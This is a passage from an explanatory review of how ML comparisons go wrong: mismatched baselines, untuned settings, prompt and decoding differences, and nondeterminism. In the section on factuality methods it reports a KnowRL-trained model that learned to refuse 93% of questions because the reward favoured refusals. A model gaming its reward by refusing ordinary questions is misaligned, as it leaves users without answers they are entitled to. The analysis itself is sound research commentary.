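HippoRAG 2, which uses a graph to choose ordinary chunks, did better, but whether it beats plain retrieval depends on the baseline. It beat dense retrieval in both studies, by 70.27 to 67.02 on MultiHop-RAG with the smaller reader and by 66.2 to 58.1 on the smallest company collection. But BM25 scored 74.7 on that company collection. Han and colleagues used dense retrieval as their plain baseline and did not test BM25, so we can't tell from their results whether the graph methods would have beaten it.

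### Swapping only the retriever

The BM25 system and the file-searching agent differ in more than their way of finding documents. BM25 searches once, while the agent can try again and used 39 times as many tokens per question at the smallest size. To separate searching from reasoning, Wang and colleagues gave the agent a BM25 search tool in place of its file tools. They kept the model, harness and call limit, and changed only the instructions that describe the tools. These are the scores on 150 questions:

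| System | 1,144 documents | 511,959 documents |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search | 81.3 | 54.8 |
| Agent searching files | 87.1 | 36.9 |
| Agent searching with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 |

At full size, replacing the agent's file tools with BM25 raised its score by 32.5 points. The agent had been failing to find documents. With the file tools, it found at least one of the needed documents for 39% of questions, compared with 78% with BM25. So the first table shows that searching with file tools scales badly, but it doesn't show that agents in general do.

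In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, changing only the retriever and keeping each agent's model and settings fixed. Every search returned ten documents with 64-token snippets, and an agent could make at most 50 tool calls. The benchmarks were BrowseComp-Plus and InfoSeek-Eval, which has 300 questions over 11.2 million Wikipedia passages. The table gives the percentage of questions that one agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, answered correctly.

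| Retriever | InfoSeek-Eval | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3 | 31.1 |
| Untrained embedding model | 58.0 | 32.4 |
| LRAT | 72.0 | 43.7 |
| ITER, current query only | 72.0 | 45.3 |
| ITER, full input | 78.7 | 49.2 |

"Untrained" here means without the extra training on agents' searches that both LRAT and ITER have had. With the same agent and the same budget per search, BM25 beats LRAT by 5.3 points on the first benchmark but loses by 12.6 on the second. A matched comparison on either benchmark alone would therefore have given a clear but incomplete answer.

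ITER's lead over LRAT could come from its different training procedure or from its extra input. LRAT receives only the current query, while ITER also receives the original question, the agent's reasoning and the agent's earlier queries. The "current query only" version of ITER removes this extra input, which separates the two effects. Compared with LRAT, the new training added nothing on InfoSeek-Eval and 1.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, while the extra input added 6.7 and 3.9 points. Most of the gain for this agent therefore came from the extra input. Nobody gave BM25 or LRAT the same input, so they might have improved as well.

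The full version of ITER beat LRAT with all six agents on both benchmarks. On BrowseComp-Plus, its lead ranged from 2.4 to 8.2 points across agents. Testing several agents makes the direction of the result more credible than testing one would, and it shows that the size of the gain depends on the agent, so a single number can't describe it.

Researchers can also score a retriever directly by measuring how much of the annotated evidence it finds, but this score doesn't always predict how many questions an agent will answer correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, with each of the six agents tested, a retriever called AgentIR found more of the evidence than an ITER model of the same size, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Yet AgentIR led on correct answers with only four of the six agents, and with three of those four its lead was about a point or less. Chen and colleagues suggest that ITER's results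 were more useful to the agents, which opened a larger share of the evidence ITER returned.

Even with the same limit per search, agents can read different total amounts because they can run different numbers of searches. On InfoSeek-Eval, the Tongyi agent averaged 17.4 tool calls with BM25 and 26.3 with the untrained embedding model, probably because it kept searching when the results were poor. Fixing the number of searches would remove this difference, but it would also limit an agent's ability to recover from a bad search by searching again, which it can do in normal use. Reporting the number of calls next to the score is a reasonable compromise.

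### What reproduced when others ran the methods again

Query rewriting changes the search text but not the retriever. A language model adds keywords to the user's query, or writes a passage that might answer it, and the retriever searches with the longer text. Most papers on these methods tested them only with BM25. In *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) ran ten of these methods in one codebase, with three retrievers, four rewriting models and nine datasets.

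The results below cover the 54 queries of TREC DL 2020, a web-search test, with GPT-4.1 as the rewriting model. Scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

| Retriever | Original query | Best rewriting | Worst rewriting | Methods that improved the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.480 | 0.675 | 0.537 | 10 of 10 |
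| SPLADE++ | 0.720 | 0.688 | 0.586 | 0 of 10 |
| BGE | 0.677 | 0.739 | 0.642 | 8 of 10 |

The published gains reproduced with BM25 and were large, but every method made the results worse with SPLADE++. Results with BGE, a dense retriever, fell in between. This is the same weak-baseline problem seen in document search. Bigdeli and colleagues explain that SPLADE++ already adds related words to a query, so a rewriting model may have little left to add.

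The ranking of the methods also depended on which model rewrote the queries. On a set of difficult queries, the correlation between the rankings for GPT-4.1 and its small version, GPT-4.1-nano, was only 0.35 (1 would mean the same order). For the large and small Qwen2.5 models it was 0.86. A claim that one rewriting method is better than another may hold only for the model that rewrote the queries. Each method also ran at its own recommended temperature rather than a shared one. Some would call this part of the method, but it leaves a small difference in decoding between them.

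Published retriever scores reproduced fairly well in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*. Velev and Spitz (2026) ran 33 retrievers on seven datasets, using public model files and documented settings without further tuning. They could compare 109 of their scores with published ones, and 76 of these pairs agreed to within two standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation that comes from the sample of queries. In the remaining 33 comparisons, 20 new scores were at least three standard errors lower than the published ones and 5 were at least three higher. Some of these differences are tiny in practice. For example, ColBERTv2's new average on BEIR, a large multi-domain benchmark, was only 0.009 below its published average.

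Velev and Spitz looked for likely causes of the larger differences but did not test them one at a time. Several older retrievers scored lower on the web-search dataset MS MARCO, perhaps because the original experiments included document titles. KaLM-Embedding scored 0.09 lower on BEIR, and they suspect the wording of the prompt was the cause. For DeepCT, the only available model file differed from the one in the original paper. HyDE, which searches with a passage written by a language model, originally used InstructGPT, which is no longer available. With a newer model, HyDE's scores rose by 0.115 and 0.137 on two datasets. Velev and Spitz could not explain two differences on another benchmark, LoTTE.

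Such differences are a problem because 67% of the papers that introduced these retrievers reuse scores from earlier work. For example, SimLM scored 0.342 on MS MARCO in the new run, 0.069 below its published score, while an older retriever, TAS-B, scored 0.340, close to its published score. Comparing the two published scores would give SimLM a lead of about 0.07, but its lead in the shared pipeline is 0.002. Missing titles could explain the drop, or, as Velev and Spitz acknowledge, they may have run a different SimLM model file from the original. Running the published model file with and without titles would help separate the two explanations.

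## What must match in base model, training data and tuning, and do published gains survive it?

A trained model's score depends on the training method, but also on the model that training started from, the training data and the settings the experimenter chose. For a fair comparison, two training methods must start from the same checkpoint (a saved model) and use the same examples. The experimenters must also put comparable effort into finding good settings for each method, and neither method's training can resemble the test more closely than the other's.

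The first two requirements are easy to state and check. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), for example, proposes a new reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. All the methods it compares use the same starting checkpoint, training data, compute budget and software for generating attempts, so only the reward function differs. The other two requirements take more work, and many published comparisons have not met them.

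### A shared learning rate can favour one method

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the standard cheap way to fine-tune a language model. It leaves the original weights W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product adds a correction to each layer:

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here x is the layer's input, h is its output, r is the rank (the width of the thin matrices) and α is a scaling constant. Researchers have proposed many variants that initialize or update A and B differently, often reporting large gains over plain LoRA.

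Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked how 64 papers on such variants had chosen their settings. Forty-six fixed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Only one varied learning rate, batch size and rank together.

They then compared nine variants with plain LoRA, searching for the best learning rate for each method. On maths problems with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the best of the ten methods scored 0.84 points higher than the worst. Across four kinds of task and models of up to 13 billion parameters, the methods' best scores were within 1–2% of each other.

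The methods reach those scores at different learning rates. In the Qwen3-0.6B test, the best rates for plain LoRA and a variant called PiSSA differed by a factor of ten. Theory suggests that the best learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ measures how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. PiSSA starts from a point with sharper curvature, so it needs smaller steps. Using the same learning rate for both methods can therefore give one its best setting and the other a poor one.

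In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), plain LoRA and a variant called LoRA-GA both peaked at 51.30 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but plain LoRA did so at a learning rate of 0.0001 and LoRA-GA at 0.0005. Comparing them at only one of those rates would probably have made one method look better than the other.

### How much faster are the new optimisers?

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW has long been the default for language models, and many papers claim that a new optimiser trains 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that several of these papers tuned their AdamW baseline badly. Those papers used a popular recipe for a model of about 100 million parameters, and changing AdamW's learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

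For a fairer test, they tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss (the model's prediction error on unseen text) by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. To turn losses into speedups, they fitted a curve for AdamW's loss L after D training tokens:

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

The curve gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss. The speedup is that number divided by the number of tokens the other optimiser used.

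No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the best speedup was about 1.1 times, and benchmark scores no longer improved over AdamW's. AdamW averaged 67.15 over ten benchmarks, and Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, averaged 66.98. The paper that introduced the optimiser Soap was one of the few that tuned its baseline separately, and the 1.4 times speedup it claimed was among the closest to the new measurements.

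The search for settings should be the same size for each optimiser, and each should be run with the best settings its search finds. Using the same settings for every optimiser would not have solved the problem, because the best values can differ widely. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune, and warns that AdamW's settings can also handicap a new optimiser.

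Even a tuned baseline can mislead if something else in the pipeline is wrong. The original comparison of the Sophia optimiser with AdamW used a tuned learning rate for AdamW, but its software did not fully shuffle the training text. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would have been with full shuffling. In later tests, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models under 0.5 billion parameters.

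Careful studies can also disagree. Another 2025 comparison ranked an optimiser called Mars above Muon, while Wen, Hall and colleagues found the reverse. Wen's team suspects that batch size explains the disagreement, since the other team's most heavily tuned runs processed at most 0.1 million tokens per step and theirs at least 0.4 million. If so, each ranking could be right at the batch sizes its study used.

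Some gains survive better baselines. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix so that training changes only its direction. At 1.2 billion parameters, using the baseline setup from the earlier study, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while Muon with ordinary weight decay was about 10% faster.

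Their other evidence is more mixed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW, but the researchers hand-picked the settings for both runs. On a public benchmark that already had a tuned Muon baseline, Muon took 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, and the final losses were almost identical (3.2782 and 3.2790).

### Training for the test

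Developers know which kinds of test will be used to evaluate their models, so they may add multiple-choice questions to the training data or choose the data mixture that does best on benchmarks. A model can then score higher because it was trained more on that kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable, and it is milder than training on the test questions themselves, which researchers agree is wrong.

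They measured the effect on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using this equation:

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, c is the point where scores rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

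They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support the explanation that newer models had been trained on more practice material. In the first, which used only older models, the researchers trained copies of the models on this material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, leads similar to those of the newer models. The leads vanished once the researchers trained the originals on the material too.

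The second used ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally score a model by which answer text it gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers presented the same questions as lists of lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised test questions would not easily explain a lead that appears only when the format changes.

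The proposed remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test. This helps compare training methods, but the test then measures how good a model is after adaptation. The researchers argue that this matters most because people rarely use base models as they are. Someone who does plan to use a model as released would still benefit from the extra task-specific training it has already had, so the unadjusted score is the relevant one for them.

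### A tool-call format that changes the ranking

Familiarity with a format can also affect a comparison of training algorithms. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) notes that differences in prompts, rewards and engineering often obscure the effects of the algorithms used to train search agents. Zhao and colleagues used a common setup for their four algorithms, which removes many of these differences.

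The algorithms differ in how they assign credit. Search-R1, the simplest, rewards only the final answer. GiGPO also compares steps that different attempts took from similar situations. IGPO rewards a search when it makes the correct answer more probable, and Tree-GRPO splits attempts into branches and compares the branches.

The experiment covered three starting models and two formats for requesting a search. One is the Hermes format, which Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned in earlier training. The other uses XML-style tags that the prompt explains. Scores are exact match, averaged over five benchmarks.

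| Starting model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | **49.5** | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | **45.2** | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.4 | **45.4** | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | **41.3** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, XML | **45.5** | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The simplest reward led in three of the five settings, but by only 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points. These results are good evidence that the more complicated rewards do not reliably help, but much weaker evidence that the simplest is best.

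With Qwen3-8B, switching the format from Hermes to XML moved Search-R1 from first place to last. Its score fell by 7.1 points, while Tree-GRPO's rose by 0.2. A paper that tested its new algorithm in Hermes and its baseline in XML could report a large gain caused only by the format.

The starting model also matters. IGPO nearly matched the leading method on Qwen3-8B in the Hermes format, but was 11 points behind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's probabilities are a poor guide to whether a search was useful, and that IGPO therefore rewards noise.

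Using the same training settings for every method can also favor some methods over others. With Qwen3-8B in the Hermes format, raising the limit from four searches per question to 32 in both training and testing lowered the scores of Search-R1, GiGPO and IGPO by about 5 points, while Tree-GRPO stayed at about 44. Most of Search-R1's lead over Tree-GRPO would disappear at the higher limit.

### Maths models under one evaluation

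In early 2025, several teams applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by its much larger R1. The teams reported better maths scores, but their evaluation software and settings differed. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, reran the released models on the same software and hardware, with decoding settings tuned for each model.

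The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a 30-question maths competition, averaged over ten random seeds. Gains are relative to R1-Distill.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | AIME 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7 | – | 22.3 | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | +0.2 | 21.3 | −1.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | +2.6 | 22.7 | +0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | +1.0 | 24.7 | +2.4 |
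| STILL-3 | 34.7 | +6.0 | 24.0 | +1.7 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | +3.3 | 24.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | +7.6 | 27.0 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | +8.3 | 30.3 | +8.0 |

Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but none of its three models was significantly better than R1-Distill in the new tests. FastCuRL and II-Thought improved modestly, and only DeepScaleR made robust gains across benchmarks. Scores on such a short exam vary a lot between seeds, so the smaller gains in the table could easily be chance.

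DeepScaleR and Open-RS1 both used reinforcement learning starting from the same checkpoint, so the 8-point gap between them on AIME 2024 must come from other differences in training, or partly from chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested finished models and did not repeat the training, so their results don't show which part of a recipe worked. They do show that a weak result from one recipe is not enough to conclude that reinforcement learning is ineffective in general.

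Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a model without this earlier training on solutions. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a reinforcement learning recipe called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to 79.4. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9, and Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning is generally still better. Their results are more mixed than that, since Oat-Zero beat the instruction-tuned version by 28.0 to 15.7 on AIME 2024.

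They also argue that models trained with reinforcement learning overfit to older benchmarks, because their scores drop from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025. The drop alone is weak evidence, since R1-Distill's score fell too, by 6.4 points. Comparing each model's gain over its starting model is more informative. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the 2024 exam and 0.1 on the 2025 exam. Another recipe, LIMR, gained 10.0 points in 2024 but scored 0.9 below its starting model in 2025. DeepScaleR's gain was nearly the same on both exams.

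Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, held up better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3 on AIME 2024 and 7.3 on AIME 2025, while OpenThinker, which another team fine-tuned from it, scored 30.5 and 26.0. This doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is a better algorithm than reinforcement learning, because OpenThinker started from a different model and learned from solutions written by a stronger one. R1-Distill had also already been trained that way before anyone applied reinforcement learning to it. Each model can be compared fairly with its own starting point, but not with models in the other group.

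### Baselines that scored too low

A paper can also exaggerate a gain by underestimating the starting model's score. In a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with scores from Qwen's official reports or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers the starting score was much too low, and in several the trained model scored worse than the starting model had in a better evaluation.

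A model's score before training may be low because of ordinary evaluation problems, such as an unsuitable prompt, a poor temperature setting, a short output limit or a scoring program that misses correct answers. Training can fix some of these by teaching the model the expected format. The score then rises, but a better prompt might have raised it just as much without any training.

Their first example is *Spurious Rewards*, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH500 from training with correct rewards and 21.4 points from training with random ones. The paper's starting score was about 49, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 for the same model. Training with random rewards therefore raised the score to about 70, only 6 points above the higher baseline.

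That 6-point figure is not a fair estimate either, because the two scores come from different pipelines. Whatever raised the starting model's score from 49 to 64 might also have raised the trained model's score. Checking this would require running both models in the better pipeline. Chandak and colleagues worked from published scores, and they asked researchers to release trained models and individual outputs with future papers so that others could run such checks. Their post gives good reason to doubt the size of the published gains, but it doesn't show that the gains were zero.

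*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) overstates the post by describing it as an attempted replication that found no improvement. The paper also cites a review showing that the problem extends beyond language models. Of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain differential equations faster than standard numerical methods, 60 under-reported how well the standard methods perform.

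The random-reward result also depended on the starting model. *Spurious Rewards* reports that rewards that worked for Qwen often failed with Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Mirage or Method?* lists other surprising claims, including that a single training example can be enough and that training only on wrong answers can match more sophisticated methods, and it is unclear when these claims hold.

An earlier study found that penalising wrong answers worked better on maths problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this on science questions and found that reinforcing only correct answers, penalising only wrong ones and doing both gave similar accuracy. The two results may both be right, since the studies used different subjects.

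### Five methods for making models more factual

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five methods meant to reduce false statements, first in a setup close to each method's original and then from one shared base model. The original papers had no base model or test set in common.

This table compares one main result for each method in its original setup. Changes are in points, and each row uses a different measure.

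| Method | Published | New result | Main difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography accuracy +5.6 over standard training | +2.6 | Substitute reward models |
| FactAlign | Long-answer factuality +24.8 | −2.6 | No general-purpose data in the mix |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 | None (the released model) |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 | About 11% of the training steps |
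| FAITH | Average precision +1.2 | +0.3 | A fifth of a pass through the data in the last stage |

None of the five reproduced in full. FLAME's factuality gain reappeared at about half the size, but its claim that the method does not reduce helpfulness did not hold. The FactAlign paper had also reported a small loss without the general-purpose data, so its gain seems to depend on that data as well as on the training algorithm. FactAlign's released model did beat its starting model by 2.7 points.

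KnowRL's accuracy gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, reproduced, but it is misleading because the accuracy measure ignores questions the model refuses to answer. The starting model refused 10.2% of the 500 questions and got 9 right, while the KnowRL model refused 93.0% and got 2 right. Measured accuracy therefore rose from 2.0% (9 of 449) to 5.7% (2 of 35).

The reward encourages refusals by giving 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points, which is more than refusing earns only if p is above two thirds. Whether training collapsed into refusals depended on the settings. KnowRL's released code sets the learning rate at ten times the paper's value, and in both runs that used the code's settings, the model ended up refusing almost everything. With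 the paper's learning rate and preliminary round of supervised training, the refusal rate during training stayed at about 0.2%.

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained every method from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them all the same way. Each method kept its own training data and procedure, so the benchmark compares the two in combination. The first two score columns show the percentage of short questions answered correctly. The last two show a combined score for long answers, which is higher when an answer has many supported, relevant claims and few unsupported or irrelevant ones.

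| Method | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.4 | 41.6 | 32.5 | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 42.4 | 32.4 | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 43.5 | 32.6 | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 40.3 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 48.9 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 17.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

No method was significantly better than the base model, except in two results on biographies. One was FactGRPO's combined score, which rose by 1.7 points, a small fraction of the published gain. FactGRPO also lost 18 points on TruthfulQA.

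The second is FAITH's precision, the share of its claims that are supported and relevant, which rose from 28.3% to 37.2%. The rise is an artefact of very short answers. FAITH averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12.0 for the base model, because its supervised training data consists of short answers to factual questions. Its combined score is close to zero because it leaves out almost everything a biography should include.

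Most of these changes came from supervised training. Four of the methods have a supervised stage of their own before the stage meant to improve factuality, and Amatya and colleagues tested the models after each stage. The second stage changed accuracy on the short questions by at most 0.7 points. For example, FactGRPO's score on TruthfulQA had already fallen to 23.6 before reinforcement learning began. Someone who compared the trained model only with the original base model would have attributed that loss to reinforcement learning.

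These results don't rule out larger gains from the methods as originally designed. FactGRPO's run lasted 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model, so it gives little evidence of what the full procedure can do. FAITH lacked its final retrieval-based correction stage because the data for it was not available in time. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. Their evidence against the published gains is strongest for KnowRL, where they tested the original team's model and found that it answered fewer questions correctly.

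## What do identical prompts and decoding require?

Two methods can use the same base model and documents but different prompts or decoding settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the settings behind the published AIME 2024 scores of 21 maths models. The scores for R1-Distill came from 64 attempts per question at temperature 0.6, with up to 32,768 tokens per response. Those for Oat-Zero came from one attempt at temperature 0, with up to 3,000 tokens. Researchers had used at least seven different evaluation programs across the 21 models.

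These are the settings to check before comparing two scores:

| Setting | What it controls | How a difference can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply | A chat model without its usual markers answers less well |
| Instructions | The task description and the requested answer format | One method gets more help with the task or format |
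| Example delimiters | The characters between solved examples in the prompt | The model may misread where an example ends |
| Temperature and top-p | How often generation departs from the most probable tokens | Each model does best at different values |
| Random seed | The random draws used in sampling | One method gets luckier draws |
| Stop rules | The text or token that ends a response | The response ends before the answer, or continues past it |
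| Maximum output length | The number of tokens before a forced stop | Long reasoning loses its final answer |
| Reasoning mode | Whether, and how much, the model reasons before answering | One method uses more computation |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits used in each calculation | Rounding changes which token comes next |
| Inference software | The program that runs the model | Default settings and the order of calculations differ |
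| Provider and hardware | Who runs the model, and on which machines | Hidden limits, errors and rounding differ |

Using the same seed for both methods controls less than matching the other settings does. Two methods usually give the model different probabilities for the next token, so the same random draws select different tokens. A fixed seed helps to repeat a run, but chance can still favor one method over the other.

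### Changing one setting at a time

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several of these settings separately on nine maths models and three benchmarks. Accuracy shifted by up to 15 points when they changed only the temperature, from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 when they changed only top-p. Running the same model on five computing clusters shifted AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill.

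Part of this variation is chance, since even averages over ten seeds typically vary by 1 or 2 points on an exam as short as AIME. But when the same team re-tested published methods, the largest gain over R1-Distill was about 8 points, so a badly chosen temperature could hide a gain of that size or produce a false one.

Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but less stable scores. An experimenter who sets every model to temperature 0 to make the results repeatable may therefore measure all of them below their best, and some further below than others.

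Short output limits also lowered accuracy, by amounts that varied with the model and benchmark. This can distort a comparison even when both methods have the same limit. If the limit cuts off a tenth of the old method's responses and none of the new method's, the new method can gain up to 10 percentage points just by being brief. Researchers can check for this by counting the responses that reach the limit, then raise the limit until few do. Some models can't handle a longer limit, though. In their re-test, Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for most models but only 4,096 for those built on Qwen2.5-Math.

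One study compared three prompt formats: a maths instruction inside the model's own chat template, the template alone, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models did best with both the instruction and the template, and lost accuracy without them. Earlier work cited in the study suggests that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template. Sending identical text to both kinds of model would therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

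The evaluation program can also affect scores, because each program has its own prompt template, inference software and answer extraction. With the model, hardware, decoding settings and seeds fixed, R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6 on AIME 2024 in both lighteval and evalchemy, two widely used programs. S1.1-7B scored 22.2 in lighteval and 17.7 in evalchemy, so R1-Distill's lead was 4.4 points in one and 8.9 in the other. Each score averages only three seeds, so chance could explain much of the difference between programs, but comparing scores across programs is still risky.

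### One character between examples

Many benchmark prompts show the model a few solved questions before the real one. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between those solved questions and tried 30 options. The table shows MMLU accuracy for four of them.

| Model | Line break | ! | # | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 |
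| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5 | 65.0 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.0 | 60.2 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.1 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 66.3 |

Across all 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst scores was 18 to 29 points for the three smaller models, 16 for Llama-3.1-70B and 46 for GPT-4o. Scores varied much less on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, by 2 to 10 points for the four open models.

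Su and colleagues conclude that the choice of delimiter can put any model in the lead, but this seems to require giving the models different delimiters. When the three smaller models share one, Llama-3.1-8B doesn't come first with any of the 30. Sharing a delimiter therefore rules out some false results, but it doesn't settle whether Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B is better, since Qwen leads when the delimiter is an exclamation mark and Gemma leads when it is a line break.

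A simple remedy is to tell the model which character separates the examples. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over the 30 characters from 49.7 to 63.9, though the two Llama models gained only about 3 points.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Evaluation programs often score multiple-choice questions by checking which option the model gives the highest probability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025, *Flaw or Artifact?*) used 12 prompt templates to compare this scoring with an LLM judge that read the model's written answers. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

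They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their results support this well for average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, but less well elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the ranking correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators checked answers to 50 of its questions and found that only 52% were consistently right or consistently wrong under all 12 prompts. So the prompt changed individual answers, even if the changes partly cancelled out in the average.

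Stronger models may be less sensitive to prompts and decoding settings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that four popular evaluation libraries all use different prompts for GPQA Diamond, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much, so the differences were not statistically significant on 198 questions. Variation of this size matters less when comparing two very different models, but anyone claiming a 3-point gain for a method still needs to use the same prompt for the method and its baseline.

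### Why temperature zero can give different answers

At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should always give the same response. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

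The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, is especially coarse. The next number above 1 that it can represent is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the problem by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders:

- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
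- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 rounds down to 1 after the first addition, and down to 1 again after the second.

Running a language model involves many long sums. To save time, the software splits a sum into parts, adds up each part separately and combines the results. The fastest way to split it depends on the batch, the set of requests that the machine processes together. On a shared server, the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using it at that moment. The type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) can also change the order of addition.

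Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel operations inside the processor. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same numbers each time. It says that the calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but that users can't control which batch their request joins.

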